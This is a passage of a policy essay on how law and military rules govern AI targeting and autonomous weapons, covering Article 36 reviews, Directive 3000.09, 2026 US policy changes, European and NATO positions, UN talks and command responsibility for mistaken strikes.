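Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision support needs legal review. Some argue that a program that ranks targets injures nobody, and that armies do not send maps, radios or spreadsheets for review. Others argue that a program that determines whom an army attacks is part of its method of warfare, whatever the supplier calls it. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that these reviews should include AI decision support.

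The broader reading makes more sense for software like Lavender, whose only purpose was to find people to attack, than for a chatbot that also writes maintenance reports. But a review would catch only some of the problems. Lawyers would probably find a ranked list lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, depending on how carefully people check it. The list could pass its review and, months later, go to officers who have only 20 seconds to check each name. A review would help more if it set conditions, such as a minimum check for each target, and if a software update or a change in working practice triggered a new review.

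### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a human to approve each shot. American diplomats have explained in UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The flexibility is useful because a crew facing a ballistic missile has less time to decide than a planning staff. But it also makes the standard hard to breach, because almost any arrangement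 includes some human judgement.

The directive divides weapons into three groups. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop. These groups correspond roughly to having a human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these definitions rather than replacing them.

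Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases. Applied to some examples, the definitions seem to give these results:

| Example | Group | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot marks one tank, and the drone finishes the attack after losing its link | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
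| An officer selects a particular column of tanks, and a missile picks one of them | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A drone searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Needed |
| Patriot, in automatic mode, defends a staffed base against missiles | Operator-supervised | Not needed |
| A separate program ranks targets for an officer | Probably not covered | Not needed |

A pilot who marks a clump of trees and leaves the software to find a vehicle there has probably not selected a specific target, so that drone would belong in the third row. The exception in the fourth row is for defence against sudden or massed attacks, which leave people very little time. The exception is reasonable, but Patriot has shot down friendly aircraft in that role.

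The directive addresses some of the problems that arise when a link fails. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request new instructions. The screen must show clearly which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement.

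#### What the directive leaves out

The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber tools and all systems "that are not weapon systems". That last exclusion will usually cover software that a headquarters buys to plan strikes, though this can depend on where someone draws the boundary of the weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions showing potential targets to operators and ranking selected targets by priority, both of which Maven does. Lawyers could argue that the artillery version of Maven, which sends fire orders to the guns once a human approves, is part of a weapon system. Even then, it would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior approval.

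The directive also does not specify who should order an attack. It names the officials who approve a new weapon, but describes those who use it only as "commanders and operators", which covers everyone from a four-star general to a private operating a drone.

### Changes since January 2026

In a memorandum on AI issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The memorandum also implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

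The memorandum removes limits that a supplier might add, including limits on matters the law leaves open, such as how long a reviewer should spend on a target. It does not relax the law of war, but it could indirectly weaken policy, because a lawful use can still break Pentagon directives, and the Pentagon can rewrite them.

The 2023 wording of Directive 3000.09 may not last. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September.

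The Senate Armed Services Committee took the opposite approach on 10 June. Its draft of the annual defence bill would write the human-judgement standard into law, so that a defence secretary could not change it alone. According to Liang, the draft would require that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version mostly left the details to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

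The draft is much firmer on nuclear weapons. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Since only the president can order a nuclear attack, this is a rare case in which American rules would both require a human to decide and specify who.

All these rules depend on people who can check whether the armed forces follow them. The draft bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office verify that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) reports that Hegseth suggested testing new weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. A policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command was meant to cut out oversight.

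### Germany, Britain and NATO

In their 2021 coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons completely beyond human control. In 2022, Germany, France and five other European countries proposed at the UN that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control "and a responsible chain of command", and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

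Unusually, the proposal mentions the chain of command, but it does not specify which level of command it means. The ban is also narrow because it covers only weapons "completely" outside human control. Few armies would want a weapon that no commander could direct, and the ban would not cover a weapon with an inattentive supervisor.

In a 2022 policy, Britain's defence ministry rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry accepts that this involvement can consist of setting a system's limits beforehand. A long-range drone could therefore satisfy the policy without anyone watching its attack, if a planner had fixed its search area.

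In 2021, NATO's members adopted principles for responsible use of AI, which cover AI in general, including decision support. The principles call for appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility, and systems that people can understand and switch off. But each member writes its own detailed rules.

An article on command responsibility from The Cove compares three such formulas used by Australia's partners, including the United States and Britain, and finds that all three rest on the same law. It ends with five draft procedures for units, because formal Australian doctrine does not yet include them. These procedures would probably help a lieutenant check a machine's nomination more than a debate over whether judgement should be "appropriate" or "context-appropriate".

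### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, diplomats discussed a "framework protocol" that few of them could define. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still provided for negotiations on an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections,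 it no longer contained the word "negotiate" or mentioned prohibitions.

The states agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the agreement a significant step forward. Løvold, who supports binding rules, thinks it gives Russia and the United States a veto over any future move towards them. Both are partly right. The experts now have a text to write, but one government can still prevent it from becoming law.

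Estimates of support for a treaty also require caution. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts 98 supporters in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiations.

#### New rules or existing law?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for those laws, agrees. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) argues that states must set limits on AI in warfare. Since 2021 the organisation has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently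 predict. It also wants limits on other autonomous weapons, including how long and over how large an area they may operate.

The case for new rules is that Article 57 depends on someone being able to judge a particular attack. A person who launches a weapon to search an area for hours may not know what it will attack, where, or who will be nearby. Existing law does not specify how much uncertainty is allowed. Commanders, engineers and lawyers could each set a different limit, and a binding rule would set the same one for all of them before a war starts.

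Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty bans. There are serious arguments for their position. The law of war already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, whatever the weapon. A detailed treaty could quickly become outdated, or ban a weapon that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives. Governments that obeyed it might also face enemies that did not. However, both countries are developing these weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding new restrictions.

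The disagreement depends partly on whether people break the current rules because they are vague or because nobody enforces them. A new treaty would help clarify the rules, but it would do much less about governments that withhold records of their strikes, unless it required them to keep and share those records.

Supporters of a treaty could also leave the consensus process, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed the practice of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Several European countries near Russia have left the mine treaty since 2025 because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, especially because these weapons matter more to modern armies than mines do.

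### Political declarations

Governments have agreed more readily on non-binding texts. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses of AI and for users to be trained to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. It expressly covers decision support as well as weapons.

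A separate series of summits has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not endorse it.

### What the rules cover

The rules with the most detail deal with weapons, while those that clearly cover advice to commanders are general or voluntary.

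| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover decision support? | Does it specify who must order an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, and its core binds as custom | Indirectly, through the duties of its users | No |
| Article 36 | Yes, for members of the protocol | Lawyers disagree | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the US armed forces | Mostly not | No |
| NATO's principles | No | Yes | No |
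| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes | No |
| Planned UN instrument | Undecided | The talks concern autonomous weapons | Undecided |
| Rules of engagement and strike orders | Yes, for the forces under them | They can | Often |

A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would therefore not have applied to the strikes in Gaza, Somalia and Iran.

The rules in the last row most often determine which echelon decides. Rules of engagement and strike orders can reserve a type of target for a general or leave it to a captain, and they can require particular checks. But governments keep many of them secret and can change them overnight. By changing such rules, the Air Force took the decision to fire away from Patriot crews, and Hegseth gave commanders more freedom over airstrikes in 2025. Some secrecy is justified because an enemy who knew the approval rules could exploit them,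 but it also means that the most important rules about who decides receive the least outside scrutiny.

An international rule that set the same level of command for approving every attack would be a mistake. A platoon under fire could not defend itself if it needed a general's approval, but letting a lieutenant approve attacks would be too permissive for a planned bombing campaign. A more workable rule would require each army to decide and record, before an operation, which level of command may approve each kind of machine-generated target and what the person approving it must check.

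### Who answers for a mistaken strike?

The last person to approve a strike is the easiest to blame. The system records who approved it and when, whereas the decisions that shaped the recommendation may have been made years earlier by dozens of people, none of whom chose this target. Superiors and suppliers who insist that a human always makes the final decision also direct investigators towards that human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

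Command responsibility should work against this by making superiors criminally liable for crimes by their forces that they failed to prevent or punish. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a prosecutor must show that a commander had effective control over the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power.

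Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. An officer who bombs a school in the honest belief that it is a barracks has probably not committed a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A machine cannot commit a crime either. If no subordinate is guilty, a general is not liable under this doctrine, even if the general chose a poor system and left no time to check it. Human Rights Watch and others call this an accountability gap.

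The American attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015 illustrates the problem, although no AI was involved. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional.

Defenders of existing law reply that superiors can be responsible for their own decisions even if no subordinate commits a crime. A commander who knows that a tenth of a target list is wrong, and still tells officers to skip the checks, has helped to plan the resulting attacks. The judges in the Galić case accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Armies can also punish negligence under their own disciplinary codes without proving intent. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so it may owe compensation even if no individual is at fault.

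The reply is right in principle, but an investigator still needs evidence of who chose what. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 helps because it assigns duties to specific offices. If a drone operator had no proper training, for instance, the armed service that certified the operator has to explain why. No comparable list of duties exists for most decision support. The Senate committee's plan to require records of target-selection logic would help if it also covered planning software and the records included who set each threshold and how much time reviewers had.

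A commander's written order can provide such evidence. The Israeli order of 7 October 2023 set out which officers could approve strikes and how many civilians they could risk killing. People can therefore ask those who issued it to justify both choices, but the public learned of the order only 14 months later, from a newspaper.
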